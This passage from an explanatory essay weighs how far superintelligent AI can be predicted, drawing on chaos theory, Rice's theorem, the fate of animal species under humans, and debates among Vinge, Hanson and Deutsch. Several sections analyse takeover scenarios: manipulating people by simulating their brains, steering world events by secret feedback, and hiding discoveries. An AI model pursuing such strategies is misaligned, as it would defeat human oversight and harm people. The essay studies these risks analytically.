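Here ln is the natural logarithm, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. An error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in a time of 1/λ. Because δ is inside the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds only the same amount to the horizon.

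Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Three round disks stand at the corners of a triangle, and a ball bounces between them without friction. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. Imagine two balls approaching a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit it at slightly different points, where the surface is tilted by angles that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave in directions at least 2d/R apart. When they have crossed the gap, the distance between them is at least

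L × 2d/R = (2 × 5/2) d = 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the error starts at 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or about 2.4 cm. That is larger than the radius of a disk, so if one ball was heading for the centre of the next disk, the other could miss the disk.

The horizon formula gives the same answer. With λ = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 per bounce, Δ = 2 cm and atom-scale precision, T is about 11.9 bounces. A player who could place the ball only to within a tenth of a millimetre would have a horizon of about 3.3 bounces, so a superintelligence with atom-scale precision could predict less than four times as far ahead. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln 1,000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3 bounces.

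Heisenberg's uncertainty principle alone would allow errors as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m for an 80-gram ball, which would extend the horizon to about 22 bounces, still a short one. Heninger therefore overstates the point when he argues that quantum mechanics rules out predicting more than 12 bounces. However, the surfaces of the ball and disks consist of jostling atoms, so 12 is a reasonable guess at what real equipment could achieve.

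Weather is the classic real-world example. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, detailed simulations do worse than past weather records for the place. From those records, forecasters can tell that July in Madrid will be hotter than January, but not whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. In simple chaotic systems, forecasters can often predict the statistics of the motion even when they cannot predict the motion itself. In more complicated ones, the statistics may also change unpredictably, or the system may settle into very different patterns depending on how it starts, which can make the outcome as hard to predict as the path.

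### Are human societies chaotic?

There is little evidence of chaos in human societies. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds some of the clearest signs in road traffic, where the flow rate can vary chaotically. Some researchers have also reported chaos in financial markets. AI Impacts is sceptical, because chaos is hard to tell from noise when so many variables are involved, and because traders who found a pattern would exploit it until it disappeared. For history as a whole, sensitive dependence would mean that a single person can have a lasting effect, and historians disagree about whether this is true. Nobody has a credible value of λ for a society, because estimating one would take either reliable equations or long records made under steady conditions, and historians have neither.

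Societies are probably chaotic in some respects and not in others. A bullet that misses a ruler by a few centimetres may change a country's politics for decades. But people correct many disturbances as they arise. If a bakery closes, for example, its customers buy bread elsewhere and somebody may open another. Some accidents even make the future easier to predict. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann called these "frozen accidents", chance events that produce a great deal of regularity. His example in *Regularities* (Gell-Mann, 2011) is the small fluctuation that produced our galaxy. A human example is the side of the road a country drives on, which might have been hard to guess beforehand but has been easy to predict since.

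In *Human unpredictability is overrated*, Turchin disputes the claim that civilizations rise and fall without following detailed, predictable arcs. Researchers in his field, cliodynamics, build mathematical models of how societies change and test them against historical data. This work is compatible with Popper's argument because Turchin doesn't offer unconditional prophecies.

Vinge's avalanche comparison holds only if small differences in starting conditions can greatly change how AI develops. Chaos theory doesn't show that they can, so the argument for this has to rest on facts about AI companies, governments and the systems themselves.

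### Programs that no general test can judge

An AI system is a computer program, and there is also a limit to what anyone can predict by checking a program before running it. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. The program would run forever if the result was "it stops" and stop if the result was "it runs forever", so either result would be wrong.

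In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from whether a program stops to its behaviour in general. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on what a program computes and not on how it is written.

No procedure can always tell whether a program will ever print the word "attack". If a tester could, someone could take any program, block everything it would normally print, and add an instruction to print "attack" once it has finished. The new program would print the word only if the original one stops, so the tester would reveal whether any given program stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

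However, a limit on judging *all* programs need not prevent anyone from judging a particular one. A program with a single instruction to print "hello" will never print "attack". Programmers can also design larger programs to be checked, for instance by limiting how many times each part can repeat, so that the whole program must stop. The seL4 kernel, a small operating-system kernel designed to be checked, has a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. A tester may also answer "not proven", and a cautious developer can refuse to run any program that gets this verdict. The developer would then reject some harmless programs, which is consistent with Rice's theorem.

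Present AI systems are hard to check mainly for other reasons. Training produces billions of numbers that nobody arranged to make proofs easy, and nobody knows how to define "does not harm people" as a mathematical property. Even a proof about a program's output wouldn't show what happens once people act on that output. Researchers might make progress on these problems, but they will never find a test that works on every program.

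Rice's theorem would also constrain a rival intelligence that wanted to build a more capable successor. No test could reliably determine, for every possible design, whether the new system would pursue the same goals. The intelligence would have to choose a design it could check or risk building a successor with different goals. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) concludes more generally that a superintelligence would be much better than humans at finding structure and proving theorems, but still couldn't answer every question.

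### What a rival intelligence could not count on

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) calls ridiculous the stories people sometimes tell in which a superintelligence gains power through an intricate chain of events, because some event in the chain would depend on a chaotic system that no intelligence could predict. In one such story, a confined AI says something to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This sets off events too intricate for any human to follow, which end with the AI in possession of factories that can kill everyone.

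Chaos may also make people harder to manipulate. A superintelligence might try to simulate someone's brain and test messages on the copy. But where neurons behave chaotically, errors typically grow about 2.7-fold in less than a second, so the copy's behaviour would soon differ from the person's. The superintelligence would then have to rely on general knowledge of what persuades people. That could still be very effective, since plenty of human behaviour is predictable and a persuader can change tactics when something doesn't work.

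The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman are more optimistic. According to AI Impacts, they think humans with narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence because intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction is impossible and people rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

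AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence helps less in chaotic conditions, but doubts that humans could keep up. The Swedish figures might only mean that chief executives also need other qualities, such as charisma. People also do badly at many tasks that are not inherently unpredictable. An AI doesn't need near-perfect foresight to win, since it only has to do better than its human opponents. The limits on prediction rule out certain success, but a plan with a 95% chance of working would still be a grave threat to those opponents.

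### Steering without seeing far ahead

Heninger concluded from the pinball example that chaos limits skill, because nobody can plan reliably for what they cannot predict. Several readers accepted his arithmetic but rejected this conclusion. One comment in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* quotes the writer Gwern's observation that expert players can keep a ball in play for days. Heninger himself had explained that they do this by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up ramps where its motion is easy to predict. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if living among chaotic systems made effective planning impossible, humans couldn't plan effectively either.

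An agent doesn't have to predict the whole path if it can observe what happens and correct course. Suppose a player on the three-disk table could reposition the ball after every bounce, to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to about half a millimetre before the next correction removed it. The player could keep the ball on course for a thousand bounces, even though a forecast made at the start would fail after three or four. Engineers control the plasma in experimental fusion reactors in a similar way, with very fast adjustments. Another commenter in the pinball discussion notes that speed, good forecasts and powerful interventions can substitute for one another, so a fast controller can manage with poor forecasts and weak interventions.

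AI Impacts points out that feedback works only if the corrections come faster than the errors grow and the controller can act on the same kind of disturbance that the system amplifies. Someone trying to control the weather by seeding clouds would have to adjust the seeding every day. A rival intelligence trying to steer world events would need good information and repeated opportunities to act. If it were working in secret, every correction would give people another chance to notice. This would matter much less if people had already put the intelligence in charge of factories, computer networks and research.

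Feedback also makes the outcome easier for an onlooker to predict, as with the taxi driver who takes another road when one is closed. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* describes intelligence as doing things that make intended results more likely. So chaos is compatible with Vingean uncertainty, and an agent that keeps correcting its course may reach its goal by a path that nobody, including the agent, could have predicted.

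Humans can also steer by feedback, as Popper recommended. He argued that because nobody can foresee all the effects of a policy, governments should pursue one specific goal at a time, watch for unintended effects and correct them. He called this "piecemeal social engineering". It works as long as people notice a mistake in time and can still undo it. Developers can often do both with today's weaker AI systems. They could not undo an existential catastrophe, and they would struggle against a rival intelligence that could respond to each correction before they made the next.

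## What the rise of humans did to other species

Other animals have lived alongside humans, a far more capable species, for tens of thousands of years. People who expect a rival intelligence to take control of the world usually argue from what happened to those animals, and so do some who doubt it.

### The second species argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asks whether humans can stay in charge of their own affairs once machines are much more intelligent than they are. He calls this "the gorilla problem". Around ten million years ago, he writes, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we [humans] deign to allow" (quoted in the Cato Institute's review of the book).

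The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, named this the "second species" argument and broke it into four claims:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. They will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

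Ngo says only that there is a significant chance of this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. He is most confident in the first claim and least confident in the second, judging each claim as if the earlier ones were true.

The history of humans and animals mainly supports the step to the fourth claim. Ngo argues that intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species has. An AI that was better at the same things could take that control away. The history of gorillas doesn't show whether AIs will have large-scale goals, or whether those goals will conflict with ours.

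The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, shortens the argument to one premise, that such AIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and one conclusion: "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and points out a large difference between the two cases: humans get to build the AIs. Gorillas had no say in what humans would want. When he has time, Carlsmith adds that humans couldn't stop superintelligent AIs whose goals conflicted with theirs. Much of the argument depends on that addition, because a more powerful species that wanted the same things as us would be far less frightening.

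All of these versions are about power. Ngo fears that humanity will become the second most powerful species and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future, which could happen even if every human survived. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* also concludes that the future would lose most of its value. That conclusion needs an extra premise about what the new species would do with its control. Predicting extinction requires the still stronger premise that the new species would want something that leaves no room for people or would not care whether they survived.

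### Large animals

Before modern humans spread around the world, every continent had many kinds of very large animal. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more. Only 11 survived to the year 1000, so 81% died out. The losses included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Very few species of mammals weighing 1 to 9 kg disappeared.

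Most of the extinctions in Australia and New Guinea happened between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, and those in the Americas began roughly 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar lost its largest animals about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago. Africa and southern Asia, where humans and their relatives had lived longest, lost fewer large animals.

Most of the large species that survived became rarer. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman et al., 2023) estimated past population sizes from the genomes of 139 living species and found declines in 91% of them, with the steepest among the largest animals. It also estimated that the total mass of large animals fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years.

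Large animals are vulnerable to hunting partly because they breed slowly. Suppose births in a population of a million exceed natural deaths by 4% a year, and hunters kill 5% a year. The population then shrinks by 1% a year and reaches zero after about 1,400 years. A hunter would see the herds fall by about a fifth over 25 years and might never connect this with his hunting. A species that could grow by 50% a year would easily survive the same losses. So people could have exterminated the largest animals without planning to, and without being especially good at killing them.

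Researchers still disagree about how much humans contributed to these extinctions. Svenning and colleagues argue that climate cannot explain them, because earlier ice ages were at least as severe and did not kill large animals disproportionately. Elephants and their relatives had survived many changes of climate over 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America before they vanished from both. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues compared losses country by country in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014) and also blamed humans. Svenning is an author of all three of these studies, so they are not fully independent.

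Other papers are more cautious about what caused the extinctions. *Destructive by nature* (2025) notes that archaeologists have found few sites linking people with the remains of the extinct animals, and that two recent models reached opposite conclusions. For South America, *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026) calls the evidence inconclusive.

The Australian evidence is especially hard to interpret. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* (2016) analysed 659 fossil dates and rejected climate as the main driver, but estimated that the animals lasted about 13,500 years after people arrived. Researchers had taken a cut on a giant kangaroo's shin bone as a sign of butchery, but according to *Australia's First Peoples* (2025), someone probably made the cut after the bone had dried out or fossilised, perhaps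 while collecting fossils.

Humans were probably the main cause of the large-animal extinctions overall, though not in every region. Even with that question unsettled, some cases are recent enough to show clearly that humans can wipe out large animals. The moas, giant flightless birds of New Zealand, disappeared within a couple of centuries of the first people's arrival. Hunters exterminated Steller's sea cow, which could weigh several tonnes, within 30 years of European sailors finding it in 1741.

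Intelligence may have helped some animals to survive. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 extinct ones. The survivors had brains 53% larger than those of extinct animals of similar size, after allowing for differences between broad groups such as primates and carnivores. The difference fell to 14% after allowing for the full family tree. Body size mattered more than brain size. A larger brain could also have helped animals cope with a changing climate as well as with hunters.

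### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer comparison because they made tools, controlled fire and had brains about as large as ours. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after modern humans began to spread through their territory in Europe.

Nobody has established why the Neanderthals died out. Modern humans may have competed with them for food, killed some of them or brought diseases. But Neanderthals were also few and scattered, and the climate was unstable. Vaesen and colleagues (2019) modelled small Neanderthal populations and found that inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and chance swings in births and deaths could have been enough to drive them extinct, without any competition from modern humans.

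The two groups also had children together, mostly between about 50,000 and 43,000 years ago. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa usually get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Different people carry different fragments, so much more than 2% of the Neanderthal genome survives across the population. Neanderthals are extinct, but some of them have billions of living descendants. Such interbreeding is not unusual among apes. The Sanger Institute's *New insights into the evolutionary history of gorillas* mentions that bonobos also carry genes from an extinct group.

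### Apes, livestock and rats

All non-human great apes are endangered or critically endangered. There are well under a million of them, against more than eight billion people. The most numerous gorillas are western lowland gorillas, whose population Strindberg and colleagues (2018) estimated at about 362,000 in 2013. They found it was falling by 2.7% a year, which would halve it in about 25 years. The main causes are hunting, Ebola and forest loss. Fewer than 800 Tapanuli orangutans remain, all in one part of Sumatra.

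Some apes have recovered because people decided to help them. In the Virunga volcanoes of central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in the 2015–2016 census, after years of work by guards and vets. This fits Russell's description, since the gorillas' own abilities had little to do with their decline or recovery.

Animals that people eat have become extremely common. Greenspoon and colleagues (2023), in "The global biomass of wild mammals", estimated the total weight of the world's mammals:

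| Group | Million tonnes | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 | 58% |
| Humans | 390 | 36% |
| Wild sea mammals | 40 | 4% |
| Wild land mammals | 20 | 2% |

The figures for wild mammals are rough. Wild land mammals, for instance, could weigh anywhere from 13 to 38 million tonnes in total. Even at the top of that range, they would weigh only about a tenth as much as all humans.

Other species have done well without anyone wanting them to. Brown rats, house mice and pigeons followed people to nearly every city in the world. Coyotes spread across most of North America in the twentieth century while government hunters tried to get rid of them. Some of the animals that people once drove out are also returning. Svenning and colleagues report that since the 1960s, wolf numbers in Europe have grown by more than 1,800% and European bison numbers by more than 16,000%, both from very low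 starting points. They attribute this largely to people becoming more tolerant of large animals.

### What an observer could have forecast

Suppose an observer 100,000 years ago knew that one species of ape would become far more capable than every other animal. She could have predicted that other species would lose control over their habitats wherever this ape wanted to live. She could have done so without foreseeing spears, ploughs or chainsaws, just as a chess player can expect to lose to Deep Blue without foreseeing its moves.

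With some knowledge of biology and of what the ape liked to eat, she could have done better. If she had given every plant-eating species of a tonne or more an 80% chance of extinction, and every mammal species under 10 kg a very small one, her forecasts would have been quite accurate for each group as a whole. But she could not have used them to identify which 11 of the 57 species in the heavier group would survive.

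She would have had the most trouble predicting fates that depended on later inventions, which illustrates Popper's point about forecasts that depend on future discoveries. The aurochs, a large wild ox, died out in Poland in 1627, but about one and a half billion domestic cattle are descended from it. Nobody could have forecast those herds without imagining farming. Blue whales were too fast for hunters until engineers developed steam-powered catcher boats and explosive harpoons in the nineteenth century. Governments banned the hunting of blue whales in the mid-1960s, but illegal Soviet whaling continued, and by the early 1970s only a few hundred of the Antarctic's original 240,000 or so were left.

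The record counts against the view that nothing can be foreseen, because other species' loss of control was foreseeable and so, to a fair extent, was the effect of body size. But anyone who had inferred from humans' superior abilities that every other species would die out would have been badly wrong. How an animal fared depended largely on its size and how slowly it bred, how useful it was to people, and how much it competed with them for land.

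It isn't obvious how humans would fare on this list. We breed slowly and occupy much of the best land, both of which count against us. We might be useful to an AI while it still needed people to run power stations and factories, but less so once machines could do that work. Unlike mammoths, however, we can choose what the AI is like before it has any power.

### Which of these fates would be a catastrophe

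Several outcomes that biologists count as success for an animal species would be existential catastrophes for humans, because they would permanently destroy most of humanity's prospects.

| What happened to the animal | Example | If it happened to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | Moa | Existential catastrophe |
| Survived only in captivity or as livestock | Aurochs, as cattle | Existential catastrophe if permanent |
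| Survived under protection | Mountain gorilla | Depends on how much freedom people kept |
| Spread without permission | Brown rat | Probably a catastrophe if permanent |
| Barely affected | Many deep-sea animals | Possibly no catastrophe |

Cattle are among the most numerous large mammals that have ever lived, but farmers decide when they breed, what they eat and when they die. Billions of humans in the same position would have lost nearly everything that makes their future worth having, so counting survivors would be the wrong way to judge the result.

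Protection is harder to classify. A mountain gorilla in a national park lives much as its ancestors did, and its prospects are no worse than theirs, except that it depends on guards. Humans have more to lose, because they might otherwise have cured diseases, settled other planets or changed how they live in ways nobody has thought of. An AI that let people do all this and intervened only to prevent wars might leave most of humanity's prospects intact, but one that kept a few million people in a comfortable reserve would not. Both outcomes fit Ngo's prediction that humans lose control of their future, so people who accept it can still disagree widely about how bad the result would be.

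Rats have kept their independence in a world run by humans, but they never had a civilization to lose. Humans who survived by scavenging in places the machines left unused, in a world run by machines, would have lost their civilization.

Neanderthals have not vanished completely, because part of them survives in their descendants. An AI can't have children with humans. But developers train AI systems on human writing, so some human ideas and habits might persist in machines after the last person had died, though few people would regard that as survival.

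### Successor species and the figure of 100%

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, writes in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that a sapient species has created a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, for example when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*. He says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which makes the base rate "about 100%". He was replying to people who point out that no major invention has ever killed everyone, and he meant to show that someone can pick past cases to support either conclusion. He did not base his own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction on this argument.

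The claim has several problems as an account of human ancestry. A species can disappear without being killed off if its whole population changes gradually until scientists give it a new name. In other cases, a new species branched off and the old one survived. Spoor and colleagues (2007) described fossils from Kenya which suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for nearly half a million years. According to Rizal and colleagues (2020), *Homo erectus* survived on Java until a little over 100,000 years ago, which was probably before modern humans reached the island.

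Species normally go extinct, given enough time. Mammal species typically last roughly a million years, so it needs no special explanation that *Homo habilis* is gone. Researchers also can't measure the intelligence of extinct species. They can estimate brain size from skulls, but Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours.

About 100,000 years ago, at least four other kinds of human were alive: Neanderthals, their Asian relatives the Denisovans, and two small-bodied species on the islands of Flores and Luzon. All four had disappeared by about 30,000 years ago, while modern humans were spreading across the same parts of the world, so modern humans probably played a part. This suggests that sharing a way of life with a more successful relative is very dangerous. But all four cases belong to a single expansion by a single species, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.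 Chimpanzees and gorillas, which lived differently, have survived.

How far this applies to AI depends on how much humans and AIs would need the same resources. Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same animals and sheltered in the same caves. An AI would need neither, but it would need energy, metals and sites for data centres. If it needed little of these, it might compete with humans about as little as humans compete with chimpanzees in a remote forest. A large and growing population of AIs would compete much more.

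### Elephants, moths and emus

The second species argument assumes that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any clear sense. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point about chimpanzees, which are cleverer than leopards but are sometimes eaten by them. Its author knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the rest. Humans are the only clear case, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

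The usual reply is that intelligence matters little until it passes some threshold, such as the ability to make better weapons than other animals are born with. This is plausible, but it weakens the comparison with AI. If humans dominate other species because they crossed a threshold, a smarter AI would dominate humans in the same way only if there is another threshold above ours, and nobody knows whether there is. An AI might still win without one by being better at what already decides contests between groups of humans.

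A commenter on the post adds that greater strength or intelligence doesn't always lead to a fight. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price published a model of animal conflict that explains why stags, for example, often back down. In its usual form, two animals meet over a prize worth V. "Hawks" always fight, and "doves" give way to hawks and share with other doves. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or of suffering an injury that costs C. If C is greater than V, a population settles down when the proportion of hawks is

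p = V/C.

If a prize is worth 2 points and an injury takes away 10, only 20% of the animals will be hawks. Peaceful behaviour persists because the harm from an injury outweighs the prize.

This is a good reason to expect restraint between rivals that can hurt each other, but a much weaker one when they are unequal. A company that clears a forest for palm oil runs almost no risk of injury from the orangutans, so its C is close to zero and it gains nothing by giving way. The model implies that humans would be safest while they could still seriously harm an AI that turned against them.

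AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* adds the objection that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonies later became independent. But some colonized peoples lost most of their population, largely through disease. The empires also depended on local labour and had to answer to voters at home, some of whom came to oppose colonial rule. It is unclear what would take the place of that labour or those voters in a conflict between humans and AIs.

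In his 2016 talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", the programmer Maciej Cegłowski described a conflict between the Australian army and emus, which he said the emus won. In November 1932 the army sent Major G. P. W. Meredith with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition against about 20,000 emus that were damaging wheat farms in Western Australia. The birds scattered into small groups and ran out of range. Soldiers mounted one gun on a truck, but the ground was too rough for them to aim it. By December Meredith claimed 986 kills, about ten rounds for each bird, and the government gave up.

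The emus won in the sense that a much more intelligent opponent tried to do something and failed. The case is a reason not to assume that the smarter side always gets its way quickly. But the army made only a small, half-hearted effort. When the government paid farmers and hunters a bounty instead, they handed in more than 57,000 emus in six months of 1934. The farmers kept their land and built fences to keep the birds out. In the early nineteenth century, settlers and sealers had already exterminated the small emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island without any campaign. Emus are still common on the mainland because Australians have no need to eliminate them.

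Rats are a better example for Cegłowski's side. People have tried for centuries to get rid of them in cities. Rats survive because they are small, hide well and breed fast, and humans would not have these advantages against an AI.

### Culture and individual brainpower

A deeper objection is that individual intelligence does not explain human power. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate because they learn from one another, so useful knowledge builds up over generations. Almost anyone can learn to use a bow, a canoe or a number system that hardly anyone could have invented alone.

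Henrich's evidence includes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. Aboriginal people there ate a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous unless prepared correctly. The explorers learned to gather it but not to prepare it properly, and both died. Their intelligence could not replace knowledge that others had accumulated over a very long time. Isolated groups that became too small have even lost skills their ancestors had, such as boat-building.

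Experiments with apes support this. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a series of tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but far better on tasks that involved learning from others. These results suggest that humans first surpass other apes in social learning, though the similar scores on the other tasks may not hold for adults.

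In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, the writer David Chapman draws a sceptical conclusion from facts like these. He says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. But if hunters drove most of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas to extinction, humans were already far more powerful than chimpanzees tens of thousands of years ago, long before farming or writing. Those hunters also depended on skills passed down from earlier generations, so the extinctions count against Chapman's dates but not against Henrich's explanation.

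If Henrich is right, a single brilliant machine with no access to human knowledge would not be very dangerous. But developers train actual AI systems on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and once one system has learned something, they can copy that system in minutes, while training a human expert takes 20 years or more. Ngo already allows for this in his version of the argument. He stresses human coordination as well as intelligence, and expects AIs to gain much of their power by copying themselves and learning from one another.

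One reply, in the LessWrong post, is that the gap between humans and chimpanzees may exist because humans accumulate knowledge and chimpanzees barely do. AIs would only accumulate it faster and better than humans, which could be a smaller advantage. This is a fair point, but faster accumulation has been decisive between human societies with very different technology. Humans could also learn from AIs' discoveries, as gorillas never could from ours, if people could understand them and the AIs did not keep them secret.

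## Whether AI would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to animals

A gorilla can watch people build a road through its forest, but it can't understand a mining licence or the metal price that makes the mine worth digging. Vinge thought people would be in a similar position after the singularity, though he sometimes used a goldfish for the comparison instead of a gorilla.

The claim that AI would be incomprehensible to humans is separate from the claim about its power. An amateur who loses to a grandmaster can often follow the grandmaster's explanation of how he won. But if Vinge is right, people would have little warning of what a rival intelligence was about to do, and few ways to tell afterwards what had gone wrong.

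### The 1998 discussion

In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, to examine only Vinge's concept of the singularity (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Vinge joined in and reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought the change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or even between a goldfish and a human.

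"Less understandable" is much weaker than "completely unknowable", the phrase from Vinge's *Wired* interview. Vinge also admitted that he liked to speculate about life after the singularity, though he felt he had no business doing it. Hanson gave up on the exercise, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

Hal Finney, a software developer, argued that even if we were like ants to AIs, we might still predict some of what the AIs did. Insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand humans tells us little. Finney asked whether the rough model of the world built into their instincts works on humans. A butterfly treats any large animal as something to avoid, which helps it escape people with nets. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done well around humans with no better model than that.

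He was right that a lesser mind can predict something about a greater one. But the insects' models come from natural selection, which took a great many generations and killed the insects whose behaviour didn't work. A particular colony can still do very badly. Poison bait works because worker ants carry food back to the nest. This is almost always sensible, and their model of food fails only when a person has put the food there to kill them. Humans have one civilization, so we would be closer to the position of a single colony than to that of ants in general.

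Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, argued that people already live with things no individual can grasp. He had heard that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and he regarded the companies that make them as superintelligences of a kind. A group can indeed understand something that none of its members fully understands alone. But each part of a 747 has engineers who understand it and can explain it to their colleagues, while a rival intelligence might include no people who could explain its parts.

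Michael Lorrey suggested that the singularity is a horizon that recedes as people's minds improve. Vinge agreed that it might look that way to a person who became more than human, but he still preferred the word "singularity" because he doubted that such a person would remain the same person. He compared the change to an embryo of a few cells becoming a child. Lorrey's point doesn't apply to people whose minds stay as they are.

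### What goldfish lack

Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* quotes with approval Hanson's own explanation of why goldfish don't understand us. Hanson argued that whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all, and on how much it knows about minds. Goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans are capable of it and also have computer science, psychology, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour. Hanson accepted that people might need new concepts to understand the most capable minds, but he saw no reason why those concepts couldn't be explained to us. He pictured a fog that thickens with distance, rather than Vinge's opaque wall across the future.

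Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist whom Vinding also quotes, argues that any future mind will have to obey the laws of physics, and that economics, game theory and evolutionary theory will describe much of how it behaves. He says he could calculate the limits of even a "Matrioshka brain", an imaginary computer built around a star to use all its energy.

Here is one such calculation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least

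E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so a computer around it at that temperature could erase at most

3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second.

A colder computer could use less energy to erase each bit, and Landauer's limit doesn't apply to steps that erase nothing. Two such computers around neighbouring stars would have to wait years for each other's messages, because nothing travels faster than light. Naam expects different patterns of information inside such a computer to compete, because its resources are finite. Chimpanzees can't work out anything comparable about a human city.

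Vinding turns these points into a general argument. Humans have two things that chimpanzees lack, symbolic language, with the science that depends on it, and technology that each generation improves. He calls these differences zero-to-one because a species can go from no physics to some physics only once. Astronomers already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a superior mind could only make those predictions slightly better. Biologists have already discovered evolution by natural selection, and nobody can discover it again. Like Henrich, Vinding credits culture with most of these advances, and he points out that the earliest humans had no science either.

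Some biologists also see language as a break rather than another step on a continuous scale. According to James Miles in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, John Maynard Smith counted language as the last of eight major transitions in evolution, which also include the origins of complex cells and sexual reproduction.

But relying on a list of eight such transitions creates a problem for Vinding. Nothing could repeat the origin of complex cells, yet several changes of similar importance came after it. So even if language and science can't arise twice, something comparable might still follow them. To rule that out, Vinding also needs to claim that language and science are general enough to cover whatever there is to understand.

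### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes that claim. He gave a two-part argument in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Deutsch argues from the theory of computation that a brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory. So the only hardware limits on human thought are speed and memory, and people can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he says, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

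The astronomer Martin Rees thinks some concepts may be as far beyond humans as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, and that no amount of extra hardware would help. Deutsch replies that any special part of a brain that grasps such concepts must be a kind of computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device could send the same signals, so anyone fitted with the device could grasp the concepts too.

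Patel objected that people differ greatly in what they understand. He cited a survey of American adults in which more than a fifth couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except in people with brain damage, the obstacle is a lack of knowledge and motivation. He compared such people to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel was not persuaded, and he also doubted that anyone could easily expand the speed and memory of a human brain.

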